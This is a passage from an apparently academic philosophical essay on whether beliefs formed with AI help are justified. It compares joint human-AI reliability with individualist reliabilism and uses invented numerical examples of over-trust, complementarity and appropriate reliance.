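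In an invented example, the system labels 100 objects as doors, but only 80 are doors and the other 20 are tall cupboards. The novice believes every label and is right 80 times. The expert knows that the system confuses the two in dim light, so she looks at the camera image before deciding. She correctly rejects 15 of the 20 false labels and wrongly rejects two real doors, so she is right 93 times. The system's reliability is 80% for both of them, while joint reliability is 80% for the novice and 93% for the expert.

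But caution doesn't always have this effect. If the expert also believed all 100 labels, only less firmly, she would be right 80 times, like the novice. She would be better calibrated but no more reliable. Or she might suspend judgement about 30 objects in dim light, 15 of them cupboards. She would then form 70 beliefs, of which 65 would be true. That is also about 93%, but it is fewer true beliefs than the novice's 80. The expert is more reliable by Goldman's measure, the share of a process's beliefs that are true, but someone who needs an answer about every object might prefer to count correct answers out of 100. Schmidt and Blatt's example shows a difference in reliability only if the expert is cautious in one of these more active ways.

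Interpretation involves more than accepting or rejecting a label. Schmidt and Blatt also discuss KIARA, a research project developing a remote-controlled robot for radiation emergencies. A police officer might use the robot to explore a suspected bomb laboratory, guided by a radiation map that it draws automatically. The map is currently designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. An officer who doesn't know this could see a clear map and believe the room is safe. If the map is correct about the solid objects, a test of its outputs would record a success even though the officer has a false and dangerous belief.

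This is strong evidence that the computer's reliability isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the computer belongs to the process that justifies the belief. The robot's battery also helps cause the officer's belief, and nobody would assess its contribution as part of the officer's reasoning. Schmidt and Blatt need a reason to include the computation and leave out the battery. Goldberg and Michaelian can supply one, which is that the computation processes information about the room and its mistakes pass into what the officer believes. A process individualist would reject that reason and include only the interpretation, treating the computer as part of the officer's surroundings.

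### A reliable human-AI interaction

Ferrario and colleagues apply computational reliabilism to the human-AI pair. One of them is Durán, a founder of the theory, so he now accepts that its unit can be an interaction as well as an algorithm. They keep the theory's original definition of justified belief for a person who accepts an AI system's output, and add one for interactions. A third party, such as a patient, is justified in believing that the output of a human-AI interaction is adequate for a task if and only if it came from an interaction that is reliable for that task.

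An interaction is reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. For predictions, "adequate" mostly means accurate. In high-stakes work, it also covers things like handling uncertainty properly and staying within the system's intended use.

The new definition concerns people outside the interaction, so it leaves open what justifies the doctor who takes part in it. Unlike Schmidt and Blatt's account, which assesses a belief, it assesses the pair's final prediction. The protocol determines how the human and the AI produce this prediction, for example by averaging their estimates. If a doctor estimates that a patient will need four days in hospital and the system estimates eight, the pair's prediction is six, which may be right even though both estimates were wrong.

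Evidence that an interaction is reliable comes from Durán's three families of indicators, applied to the human and the AI system together. Technical performance then includes how well people override the system's mistakes, and scientific practice includes whether their background knowledge suits the task. The social indicators include training and whether anyone tells users when an update changes the system's behaviour.

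### The formula for complementarity

Ferrario and colleagues pay most attention to complementarity, the case in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. Researchers test for it with a measure called complementarity team performance, or CTP. Let *L*(human), *L*(AI) and *L*(pair) be the errors that each makes on the same set of cases. Then:

CTP = 1 if *L*(pair) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}, and CTP = 0 otherwise

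The expression "min" picks out the smaller of the two errors, so the pair has to beat whichever of its members is better.

Suppose the three programmers, who each used a model that diagnosed 90 of 100 bugs correctly, would each have diagnosed only 60 correctly without it. The error rate is then 40% for the human alone and 10% for the AI alone, so the pair has to get below 10% for a CTP of 1. The programmer who tested every diagnosis had an error rate of 4%, so her CTP is 1. The one who distrusted machines had an error rate of 30%, which is better than working alone but worse than the model, so CTP is 0. The one who accepted everything had an error rate of exactly 10%, and her CTP is also 0 because the formula requires a strict improvement.

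The last result shows why complementarity isn't necessary for reliability. If 90% is good enough for the task, her interaction with the model is reliable, although she adds nothing to the model's accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues make the same point with a perfect AI. Nobody can improve on an error of zero, so complementarity is impossible, but a person who defers to such a system can still be part of a reliable interaction. Their more realistic example is Clarice, a forensic examiner who compares recorded voices with the help of a speaker-recognition tool. She and the tool are both very accurate under the conditions for which the laboratory has validated the tool, and they usually agree. Together they are only slightly more accurate than the better of the two alone, but their work is still highly reliable.

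Complementarity is also not sufficient for reliability. If a human is right 40% of the time, an AI 45% and the pair 50%, CTP is 1 but the pair is wrong half the time. The overall result may also hide failures with particular groups. A doctor and an AI could do better together than either would alone across all patients, but worse than the AI alone for patients with dark skin.

Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as evidence of reliability rather than part of its definition. A history of complementarity supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable if either the human or the AI had acted alone. This evidence is stronger if the improvement is large, lasts through changes to the system and doesn't take too much effort.

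They measure the improvement by subtracting the pair's error from the smaller of the individual errors. For the careful programmer this is 10% − 4%, or six percentage points. To allow for effort, they subtract λ*c*, where *c* is the effort the interaction takes and λ is the improvement an institution demands for each unit of effort. (This *c* is unrelated to the *c* in the formula for joint reliability.) Suppose her tests take 500 minutes and her company wants at least one percentage point for every 100 minutes. The tests then have to bring an improvement of five points to be worthwhile, and they bring six.

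Complementarity is less clearly useful as evidence of reliability. Researchers have to measure the pair's error to calculate CTP, and that error already directly estimates the pair's reliability. Someone who knows that the careful programmer is right 96% of the time learns nothing more about her success rate from her CTP of 1, but does learn that both she and the model are contributing. This may help predict how the pair will do if one of them changes, and it shows whether the work is a good use of her time.

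Researchers can calculate CTP only when they know the right answers, so the programmer can't use it to decide whether to accept today's diagnosis. They also need to know what she and the model would each have concluded alone, which ordinary records of her work rarely contain.

### Unreliable models in reliable pairs

According to Ferrario and colleagues, an AI system that is unreliable by itself can still be part of a reliable interaction if the protocol limits its influence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a second reviewer. A system's poor record may even help by prompting people to check its work.

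One of their examples is Jack, a mathematics student who does exercises with a free language model. The model makes plausible mistakes, skips assumptions and occasionally invents steps. Jack has it show its intermediate steps and calculate the answer in other ways, then tests unusual cases and checks the result against textbooks. He often corrects the model's mistakes, and its solutions sometimes lead him to correct his own.

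Suppose the model answers 40% of the exercises correctly, and Jack's final answer is right 95% of the time when the model is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Their joint reliability is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 86%. If Jack would have got 80% without the model, using it raises his score by six percentage points, even though it is wrong more often than not.

The comparison with Jack alone matters because a high joint reliability may come entirely from the student. A student who ignored the model and got 86% would have the same joint reliability as Jack. The two students differ in complementarity, with a CTP of 1 for Jack and 0 for the other student, who does no better with the model than without it.

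Pairs like Jack's also require a lot of the user. If the model is right 40% of the time, even a user who never rejects a correct answer has to correct at least five out of six of the model's errors for the pair to reach 90% (0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9). This is more feasible in mathematics, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one, than in a field where the user would have to redo the whole task to find a mistake.

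Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless give Jack's interaction a low overall rating, because nobody has tested the model thoroughly on mathematics and no institution endorses it for that purpose. It would be better to say that other people have little evidence of how reliable the interaction is. If Jack is right 86% of the time, the lack of an endorsement doesn't change that, though it gives a classmate who wants to copy his answers less reason to trust them.

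### Whether minds have to extend into tools

Describing a process as running through a person and a machine can suggest that the machine is literally part of the person's mind. Clark and Chalmers made a similar argument about Otto, holding that he and his notebook form a single memory system. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins described an airliner's crew and instruments as one system that remembers the plane's speeds. Ferrario and colleagues cite both lines of work to support assessing human-AI interactions as wholes.

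The argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim. Michaelian intends distributed reliabilism to be neutral about whether tools become parts of minds, and Goldberg is also neutral. Their claim is about which processes matter when we assess a belief. A hospital can measure how often a laboratory test, together with the doctor who reads it, leads to the right diagnosis without deciding whether the laboratory is part of the doctor's mind. Michaelian and Arango-Muñoz go further in one respect and allow that a system of people and technology may itself know things. But the programmer's belief about line 47 is her own, and we can ask whether it is justified without settling whether she and the model jointly know anything.

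If the joint process is only something we choose to assess, we could also have chosen the model or the user. This causes no practical problem, because a company can measure all three. But a reliabilist needs to know which process determines whether the belief is justified. If the model is right 90% of the time and the programmer 70%, the reliabilist needs a better reason for using one figure than that we chose to assess that process.

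Goldberg's comparison with memory gives a better reason to include the model. We trace a remembered belief back to how the person learned it because faults in the learning remain in the belief. Faults in a model's answer remain in the user's belief in the same way. This argument requires no claim about where minds end, but it depends on treating a source outside the person like that person's own past thinking. A process individualist can accept that the programmer and the model are right 96% of the time and still deny that this figure determines whether the programmer's belief is justified.

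## The view that the user's own thinking is the unit

Process individualists don't deny that the model affects what the programmer believes. Malmgren (2011), in a review of *Relying on Others*, points out that denying this would be hopeless, because other people's thinking obviously helps to cause many of our beliefs. Individualists claim only that the justification of the programmer's belief depends on the processes in her own mind. They treat the model's computation as part of the surroundings in which she thinks, like the light in the room.

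Malmgren finds some intuitive support for this view in Goldman's remark that justification seems to depend on how a person "deals with his environmental input". When we ask whether the programmer is justified, we seem to be asking how well she handled her own input, not how well a colleague or a machine handled theirs.

The individualist therefore mainly assesses the user's policy for accepting a model's answers, and counts over-trust as a fault in the user alone. Suppose she believes whatever any model tells her, even about obscure languages in which models often fail. Her way of forming beliefs produces many false ones, so even her true beliefs are poorly justified. She could correct this by running tests, without any change to the model. But someone can also rely on a model too much through bad luck. If a normally excellent model develops a hidden defect, its users rely on it more than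 its reliability supports, though their habits may be good.

### The user's filter

A simple model in Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, gives an idea of how much the user's thinking can achieve. Let *a* be the chance that an AI's statement is true, and *b* the chance that the user sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a statement she believes is true is:

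*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, this comes to about 93%. Out of 100 statements, she believes 54 true ones and 4 false ones, and ignores 36 false ones and 6 true ones. If she can only guess which statements are true, *b* is 0.5, and her beliefs are right 60% of the time, as often as the AI is.

Iizuka doesn't claim that real users filter this well. They have to rely on signs of truth, and an AI's mistakes may not show in the ways people's do. Users may also see human traits in a computer program (the ELIZA effect) and apply filters that work only on people. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys how we decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

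The formula also shows that the user's thinking has no success rate by itself. With the same filter of 0.9, her beliefs are right 99% of the time if the AI is right 90% of the time, but only 69% of the time if the AI is right 20% of the time. An individualist therefore has to specify the surroundings, which makes the view closer to the joint view than it first appears. The two views can still differ on how broadly to define those surroundings. On the joint view, the model she is actually using is what matters, whereas an individualist can consider the whole range of models that people like her come across.

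### The doctor who guesses

The best case for counting other people's thinking as part of a believer's surroundings comes from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt, whom Gerken quotes. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and says that the patient certainly has it, and the patient believes this. Suppose instead that the test only looks thorough and the doctor is guessing. Schmitt judges that the patient is just as justified in believing the diagnosis. If the doctor's thinking were part of the process that forms the belief, as Goldberg holds, the belief would then be unjustified.

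In a similar case with AI, a company runs two versions of a model behind the same interface. One diagnoses 90% of bugs correctly, and the other, after a bad update, only 40%, in equally confident prose. Two programmers with the same habits and past experience paste in the same code, and both versions correctly trace the bug to line 47. Neither programmer can tell which version she has. It seems strange to call only one of them justified when both have done the same thing, yet on the joint view they took part in processes with very different success rates.

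Goldberg's answer, as Gerken reports it, starts from two more of Schmitt's variations. In one the doctor fakes the test, and in the other the patient hallucinates the whole visit. Schmitt is confident that the patient is equally justified when the doctor guesses, and thinks the same may hold when the doctor fakes the test, but doesn't extend the verdict to the hallucination. Goldberg finds this puzzling, because the only support for the verdict seems to be that the patient can't tell the difference, which is equally true of the hallucination. Goldberg adds that the verdict breaks the link between justification and truth, and that two hearers can be equally responsible without being equally justified. The second programmer's innocence doesn't make the damaged model's answers more likely to be true.

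Gerken replies that an individualist has a better reason for Schmitt's verdict. If doctors are generally reliable about medical matters, believing them is a reliable process, and one doctor who guesses doesn't change that. The process is in the patient's head, but its success rate depends on the patient's whole social environment, whether or not the patient knows anything about it, so the link with truth remains. The hallucinating patient is different because something has gone wrong in that patient's own mind.

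On this reply, there is still something wrong with the second programmer's belief. Gerken distinguishes global reliability, which is reliability in the environment in general, from local reliability, which is reliability in situations like the present one. In a well-known example of Goldman's, someone looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The belief that it is a barn is justified because the person's eyesight is globally reliable, but it isn't knowledge because recognising barns by sight is unreliable in that area. An individualist can treat the programmer's case similarly, since the damaged model happened to be right, and say that her belief was justified but wasn't knowledge.

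How well this works for AI depends on how many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 programmers accept every diagnosis, and 100 of them have the damaged version. Across the group, the diagnoses they accept are right 85% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%), so an individualist can assign that rate to all of them. On the joint view, the rate is 90% for the 900 with the working version and 40% for the other 100. If the company then sends everyone the damaged version, the group's rate falls to 40% and all 1,000 lose their justification, though none has changed how she thinks. The individualist could avoid this by averaging over earlier months, but would then have to say how far back to go. A bad update to a popular model can change the whole environment at once, whereas one doctor who guesses is a small exception among thousands.

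### Inputs that are not beliefs

Gerken also rejects the comparison with memory that Goldberg uses to extend the process. If I form a belief carelessly and remember it later, the careless step was mine, but someone who believes a speaker whose unreliability is undetectable has not used any unreliable process of their own. Goldberg's account therefore makes a blameless person's belief unjustified because of somebody else's thinking. The programmer with the damaged model is in the same position.

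Goldberg's supporters can answer that this is a criticism of the belief, not of the person. Reliabilists already accept such results within a single mind. If an undetectable injury makes someone's memory unreliable, the resulting beliefs are unjustified under Goldman's basic test, though the person isn't to blame. But the difference Gerken describes remains, because the injured memory belongs to the person whose belief we are assessing.

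Malmgren adds that a lack of justification can carry over in memory and inference because both start from beliefs. A piece of testimony isn't the sort of thing that can be justified, and neither is the text on the programmer's screen, although both can come from reliable or unreliable sources.

A wider category of inputs would also include people who aren't informants. In one of Malmgren's examples, someone sees a person running furiously from the beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming. The conclusion is only as reliable as the runner's beliefs, but the runner hasn't told anyone anything. In another, a man chooses his news sources by rules a grandparent taught him decades earlier, so his beliefs about the news depend partly on how reliable the grandparent was. Malmgren doubts there is an obvious way to exclude such people. The same problem arises for a language model, since the programmer's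 success depends on the judgement of everyone who helped choose or grade its training data.

Goldman's category may need revising anyway. In *Dependent reliability*, Grundmann argues that conditional reliability has serious problems and should be replaced by "dependent reliability", and that dependently reliable processes can take inputs that aren't beliefs. This mostly helps the joint view. Gerken suspected Goldberg of tailoring the category to fit testimony, but Grundmann presents a wider category as an improvement to reliabilism in general. The step from the text on the screen to the programmer's belief could then be a dependent process, without anyone having to attribute beliefs to the model. However, some inputs that aren't beliefs, such as the visual impression of the words, are inside the believer's head. An individualist could therefore accept Grundmann's revision and still leave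 the model out.

Conditional reliability is also a problem for the programmer's own reasoning about the model. She may trust it because it has been right so far. But the same record fits the prediction that it will be right until Tuesday and wrong afterwards, along with countless other strange predictions, nearly all of them false. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". *Conditional reliability and induction* (Stewart, 2026) explains that the riddle can be used to argue that inductive inference is conditionally unreliable and therefore never justifies anything. Stewart's solution uses inferential dispositions, which suits an individualist quite well because the programmer's disposition to expect the model to keep being right is a fact about her.

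### Speakers, clocks and chatbots

Goldberg agrees with the individualists about clocks. As Michaelian explains, Goldberg relies on Goldman's distinction between psychological and "brute-causal" processes, and counts a clock's workings as brute-causal. Goldberg also thinks that what Norman the clairvoyant lacks is responsibility. So if a language model is like a clock, under Goldberg's theory it is part of the programmer's surroundings, and she is again assessed on her own thinking.

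Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, classes generative AI as an instrument, like a thermometer. Pritchard holds that we can trust an informant as a person only if they believe what they tell us. In an example borrowed from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she teaches, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. Pritchard argues that generative AI can't even betray us in this way, because it doesn't understand what it produces and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it. Pritchard acknowledges that some people dispute the claim about understanding, and the claim that models merely mimic reasoning becomes harder to defend as they solve harder problems.

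But people don't treat chatbots much like thermometers. Petruzella (2026) observes that we assess AI outputs for truth, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources, as we do with testimony. Iizuka discusses Billy Wheeler's proposal that a machine can be a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT could do this, but was willing to treat some machines as "quasi-testifiers" and apply theories of testimony to them.

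Iizuka suggests looking at how the user takes the output. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 and concludes that it is about 1:55 has interpreted the reading. Similarly, a programmer who reads "the bug is on line 47" and concludes only that something near the loop is probably wrong is treating the model as an instrument. If she takes the sentence at face value, she is treating the model as a testifier. This is an attractive description of what users do, but it would be an odd way to apply Goldberg's rule. If two users read the same answer, the process would extend into the model for a credulous user but stop at the screen for a sceptical one.

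If Michaelian is right about the thermometer case, the classification doesn't matter, because the thermometer belongs to the process if the speaker does. An individualist can accept the comparison but argue that the thermometer is plainly part of the surroundings, so the speaker is too. The case is therefore a problem for Goldberg's middle position, but it doesn't show which of the other two views to adopt instead. Goldberg's position is also the hardest to apply to AI, because it alone requires us to decide whether a language model is more like a person or a clock.

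### Credit and integration

Virtue reliabilists also give the user a central role, because they think knowledge has to be to the knower's credit. In earlier work that Michaelian discusses, Pritchard proposed that the reliable process behind a belief must therefore be integrated into the person's "cognitive character". The process may include a tool, so this isn't strict individualism, but the tool counts towards knowledge only if it is properly integrated into the user's thinking.

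The case of Alvin shows why reliability might not be enough for knowledge. A brain lesion causes Alvin to form reliably true beliefs about sums, though he has no idea why they are true. Most people judge that he doesn't know the answers, and a virtue reliabilist can explain this judgment by saying that his success has nothing to do with his abilities. A user who copies a model's answers without thinking seems a bit like Alvin.

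Requiring a person to deserve too much of the credit would rule out a lot of ordinary knowledge. In Krist Vaesen's example, a baggage inspector called Sissi uses a new scanner to find a bomb she would have missed with the old one. The scanner explains her success better than her skill does, but she surely knows that the bomb is there. Pritchard therefore requires only that the person deserve a significant share of the credit. According to Michaelian, Pritchard allows several ways for a process to become integrated: the person may know that it is reliable and why, it may be more or less innate, or the person may have used it successfully for a long time.

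Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, apply this idea to AI that people use without noticing it. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user. An early version often stays silent when a closed door is ahead. One user, Amna, keeps bumping into doors until she learns to believe the device when it speaks and to infer nothing from its silence. Her way of using the device is now reliable, even though the device is as unreliable as before. Naeem and Hauser therefore hold that she integrates her process of using the device, not the device itself.

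Integration also requires her to be able to notice if the process stops working. Another user, Saira, is a computer engineer who studies EarSpeak's code and training data, so she knows when it is likely to fail. Most people can't do that, and even engineers often can't explain what a neural network is doing. But Orestis Palermos and others have argued that long use can be enough. The beliefs that someone gets from a tool mix with their other beliefs, and when they clash, the person feels that something is wrong. If Saira knows that there is a table in her kitchen and EarSpeak doesn't mention it, she will start paying attention to EarSpeak.

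Palermos thinks the conditions for this kind of integration are the same as those for a tool to become part of someone's mind. Naeem and Hauser separate the two sets of conditions, which seems right. Someone can use a chatbot so fluently that it works like a part of their memory, and still have no sense of when it is wrong. This is a particularly bad kind of over-trust, because the user no longer notices that they are trusting it.

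Whether users can notice errors depends a lot on what they already know. Naeem and Hauser describe a heart specialist whose surgical AI recommends cutting an important vein. She knows from years of training that this vein needs great care, so she suspects the AI. Faiza, who isn't a marine biologist, asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She would reject the answer that they get it directly from the sun, because she knows the deep sea is dark, but she would probably believe that they eat certain rocks. Naeem and Hauser recommend that experts operate expert systems, that designers make AI fail conspicuously, and that systems prone to many subtle errors keep drawing the user's attention to themselves.

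Faiza's case is awkward for the credit requirement. Suppose the chatbot is right about deep-sea biology 99% of the time. She would have believed its answer about rocks too, so she deserves little credit when an answer is correct. Yet people seem to learn from encyclopaedias without being able to catch subtle mistakes in them. A virtue reliabilist could give her credit for choosing a good source, and Naeem and Hauser allow that a user can learn from expert testimony or a good track record that a system is reliable. But if that is enough, her belief is still likely to be true almost entirely because of processes outside her head.

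Pritchard (2026) would deny that Faiza has knowledge for a different reason. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a flaw that makes it nearly jam on every jump. It is reliable but not safe, because it could easily have failed. Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe in this sense, and that trusting it is therefore not a way to gain knowledge, however often it is right. The programmer can do better than Faiza because she doesn't have to trust the diagnosis. She can change the loop on line 47 and run a test that would fail if the model were wrong.

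## How a user's over-trust enters the reliability of the pair

A programmer who never runs such a test may be relying on the model more than its record supports. An individualist counts that as a fault in the programmer's own thinking. If reliability belongs to the interaction, it is also a fault in the process that is supposed to justify her belief. This is an awkward consequence of the joint view, because people could then weaken the case for trusting a model by trusting it too much.

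### The argument

In *Reliabilism Applied*, sotto voce complains that the model sounds uniformly confident and that users treat its answers as more reliable than they are. Users' over-trust doesn't affect the reliability of the model alone, but it is part of the process if the process is the whole interaction. sotto voce concludes that a user who consistently over-trusts is contributing to an unreliable process.

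Reliability belongs to types of process, so accepting one answer unread doesn't change the pair's reliability. If a user consistently accepts answers unread, that habit is part of their acceptance policy, and on the joint view two programmers with different policies take part in different processes.

Her trust is warranted only if the process is reliable, and the reliability of the process depends on her trust. This circularity is harmless because testers can measure the model's reliability without her, and that reliability is the standard for whether she over-trusts. Her policy for trusting the model and the model's reliability together determine how often she is right. Sotto voce doesn't specify how much difference her over-trust makes, but for the simplest kind of over-trust, the effect is less alarming than the argument suggests.

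### What accepting everything costs

The earlier formula for joint reliability used the chances that the user ends up right when the model is right and when it is wrong. To see the effect of trust, we can split each of these into her decision to accept or reject the answer and what happens after a rejection. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *a* the chance that she accepts a right answer, and *b* the chance that she accepts a wrong one. (In the earlier formula, *a* was the chance of ending up right.) If she rejects an answer, she works out her own. Let *h*₁ be the chance that her own answer is right when the model's was right, and *h*₀ the chance that it is right when the model's was wrong. Then:

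joint reliability = *m*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*₁] + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)*h*₀

When the model is right, the user can end up right by accepting its answer, or by rejecting it and finding a right answer anyway. When the model is wrong, she can end up right only by rejecting its answer and finding a right one herself.

As an illustration, suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and a user who rejects an answer is right half the time, whether or not the model was. Here are three invented users:

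| User | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Joint reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 98% | 40% | 92.1% |
| Deferring | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Distrustful | 80% | 20% | 85% |

On 1,000 bugs, the model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The discerning user rejects 60 of the wrong answers and repairs 30 of them. She also rejects 18 right answers and spoils 9 of them, so she ends with 21 more right answers than the model. The distrustful user repairs 40 wrong answers but spoils 90 right ones, so she ends with 50 fewer than the model.

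A user who always defers to the model corrects none of its mistakes and rejects none of its right answers, so the pair is exactly as reliable as the model, however good she is at finding bugs herself. Accepting too much therefore forgoes a gain, in this case 2.1 percentage points, but only rejecting right answers can make the pair less reliable than the model.

This makes sotto voce's conclusion too strong as it stands. A programmer who accepts everything from this model is part of a process that is right 90% of the time. If 90% is enough for justified belief, then on the joint view her beliefs are justified even though she over-trusts the model.

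Goldman's condition about other available processes explained why Jones shouldn't ignore the parents' evidence, but it doesn't help much here. The programmer could have tested the diagnosis. If it was wrong, a good test would have changed her mind, so her belief is unjustified. But if it was right, the test would have confirmed it, so her belief is still justified. Her carelessness therefore counts against her only when the diagnosis is wrong. Someone who thinks carelessness should count against all her beliefs has a reason to prefer the individualist's view.

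### Why distrust can be worse

The distrustful user catches 80% of the model's errors and the discerning user only 60%, but the distrustful user also rejects 20% of the right answers, compared with 2% for the discerning user. Because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, rejecting answers that show a warning sign does more good than harm only if the sign is more than nine times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The discerning user rejects wrong answers at 30 times the rate of right ones, while the distrustful user rejects them at only four times the rate.

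*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general version of this rule. It treats checking an AI's work as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The threshold for rejecting an answer should be the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, multiplied by the stakes of changing a right answer relative to those of missing a wrong one. A user over-relies on the AI when their threshold is too high for the stakes, and is reflexively suspicious when it is too low.

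Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled right answer. The threshold falls from 9 to 0.9, and the distrustful user now does slightly better than the discerning one. She misses 60 errors and spoils 90 right answers, for 690 units of harm. The discerning user misses 70 errors and spoils 9 right answers, for 709 units, and the deferring user misses 100 errors, for 1,000. Habitually accepting the model's answers can therefore be sensible for a hobby project but reckless for a medical device.

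To correct over-trust, users have to know when to accept a model's answers. Accepting them about as often as they are right is a widely accepted standard, according to Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, but they point out that it isn't enough. It can even make the pair less reliable. If a user accepts 90% of our model's answers but picks them at random, joint reliability is 86%, lower than the 90% she would get by accepting everything.

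Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, the final decisions may be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time. If the person can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, their decisions are expected to be right 58% of the time. More generally, such a person can't be expected to beat an AI that does better than chance, whatever share of its recommendations they accept, and advising them to trust it less would make their decisions worse.

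### Where over-trust does more harm

The analysis so far holds the model's accuracy fixed, but a user's over-trust can lower it. Someone who thinks the model will work out what she means has little reason to describe a bug carefully. In the earlier example of detailed and vague descriptions, the careful team got right answers 91.5% of the time and the careless team 67%. If both teams accept every answer, vague descriptions lower the careless team's accuracy by 24.5 percentage points, more than ten times what the deferring user lost by never rejecting an answer.

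The careless team is still at least as reliable as the model if we measure the model on the team's own prompts. But a test with standard prompts would not reveal the loss in reliability, because it would give the model the same score for both teams.

Over-trust also affects which tasks people give a model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the kinds of bug it handles well and 50% of the time on others. A programmer who accepts every answer is right 88% of the time if 5% of her tasks are of the second kind. If she trusts the model with anything and that share rises to 30%, she is right 78% of the time. How much she loses depends on what she would have done with the extra tasks otherwise. If she would have been right half the time on her own, asking the model didn't lower her accuracy. If she could have taken them to a colleague who is right 80% of the time, she would have been right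 85.5% of the time overall.

Experts lose the most reliability by deferring to a model. If a programmer who is right about 95% of bugs by herself accepts every answer from a model that is right about 90%, the pair is right about 90%. That is less than she achieves alone, and further below the 99.5% the pair would reach if she recognised all the model's errors and was right about 95% of those bugs too.

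Even non-experts may know something that the model's answer leaves out, such as how common a problem is. Mikhaylova and colleagues analyse over-reliance as a form of base rate neglect, in which people judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and forget how common it is overall. For example, a security tool might check 1,000 changes to a program, 50 of which contain a vulnerability, and flag 45 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 safe changes. It would classify 90% of the changes correctly, but only 45 of its 140 alarms, about 32%, would be real. A programmer who believed every alarm because the tool is "90% accurate" would be wrong roughly two times in three.

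A programmer who ignored the tool and assumed that every change was safe would be right 95% of the time but would never find a vulnerability. When some errors matter much more than others, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% can be worthwhile, so the overall success rate may not show whether someone relies on a tool too much.

The model also affects how easily a user can avoid over-trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that people may do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence better indicates when it is wrong. In our formula, the user who accepts everything from a uniformly confident model is right 90% of the time. Suppose another model is right only 88% of the time, but its expressions of doubt let her reject 80% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. If she is right half the time after rejecting an answer, she is right nearly 92% of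 the time overall.

### Confidence and withheld judgement

Joint reliability is a count of true beliefs or correct decisions, so it can miss over-trust that shows only in how confident someone is. If two programmers believe every diagnosis from a model that is right 90% of the time, each has the same joint reliability with the model, even if one is certain each time and the other is 90% confident.

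A standard way to score stated probabilities is to square the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the belief is true, 0 if it is false), then average over all cases. Lower scores are better. The certain programmer scores 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1², or 0.10. The other scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. The difference is small because most of the error comes from not knowing which diagnoses are wrong, and neither programmer knows that.

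The practical difference can be larger. If a bad fix wastes two hours and a test takes five minutes, skipping the test wastes 12 minutes on average. The programmer who is 90% confident will see that testing is worthwhile, but the one who is certain will see no point in it. Testing will make the first programmer right more often, so her better calibration will improve joint reliability after all.

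The formula also assumes that a user who rejects an answer has to produce another. If she can suspend judgement instead, over-trust is a greater disadvantage. Out of 1,000 answers, the discerning user believes 882 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so 95.7% of her beliefs are true. The distrustful user believes 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97.3% of her beliefs are true. The deferring user's figure is still 90%. By Goldman's measure, the distrustful user is now the most reliable, although she has no opinion about 260 of the bugs.

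### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers who run experiments on people working with AI usually ask whether people's reliance on the AI is "appropriate", but they disagree about what this means. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, that people should accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. On this view, over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

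The distrustful user accepts 20% of wrong answers, the lowest share of our three users, but she gets the worst results. If we measure over-reliance by that share, a training course that turned discerning users into distrustful ones would look like a success. This seems to happen in practice, since *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites interventions that reduced over-reliance without making people's reliance more appropriate.

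The traditional view also can't separate people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice and answer again. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
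- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep the right answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Someone who accepts everything the AI says scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take this approach.

Neither ratio means much without the other. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of about 72%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But this means that this group switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, and they switched to right advice only 30% of the time. They could barely tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. People who also saw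 which words had influenced the AI switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests slightly better judgement.

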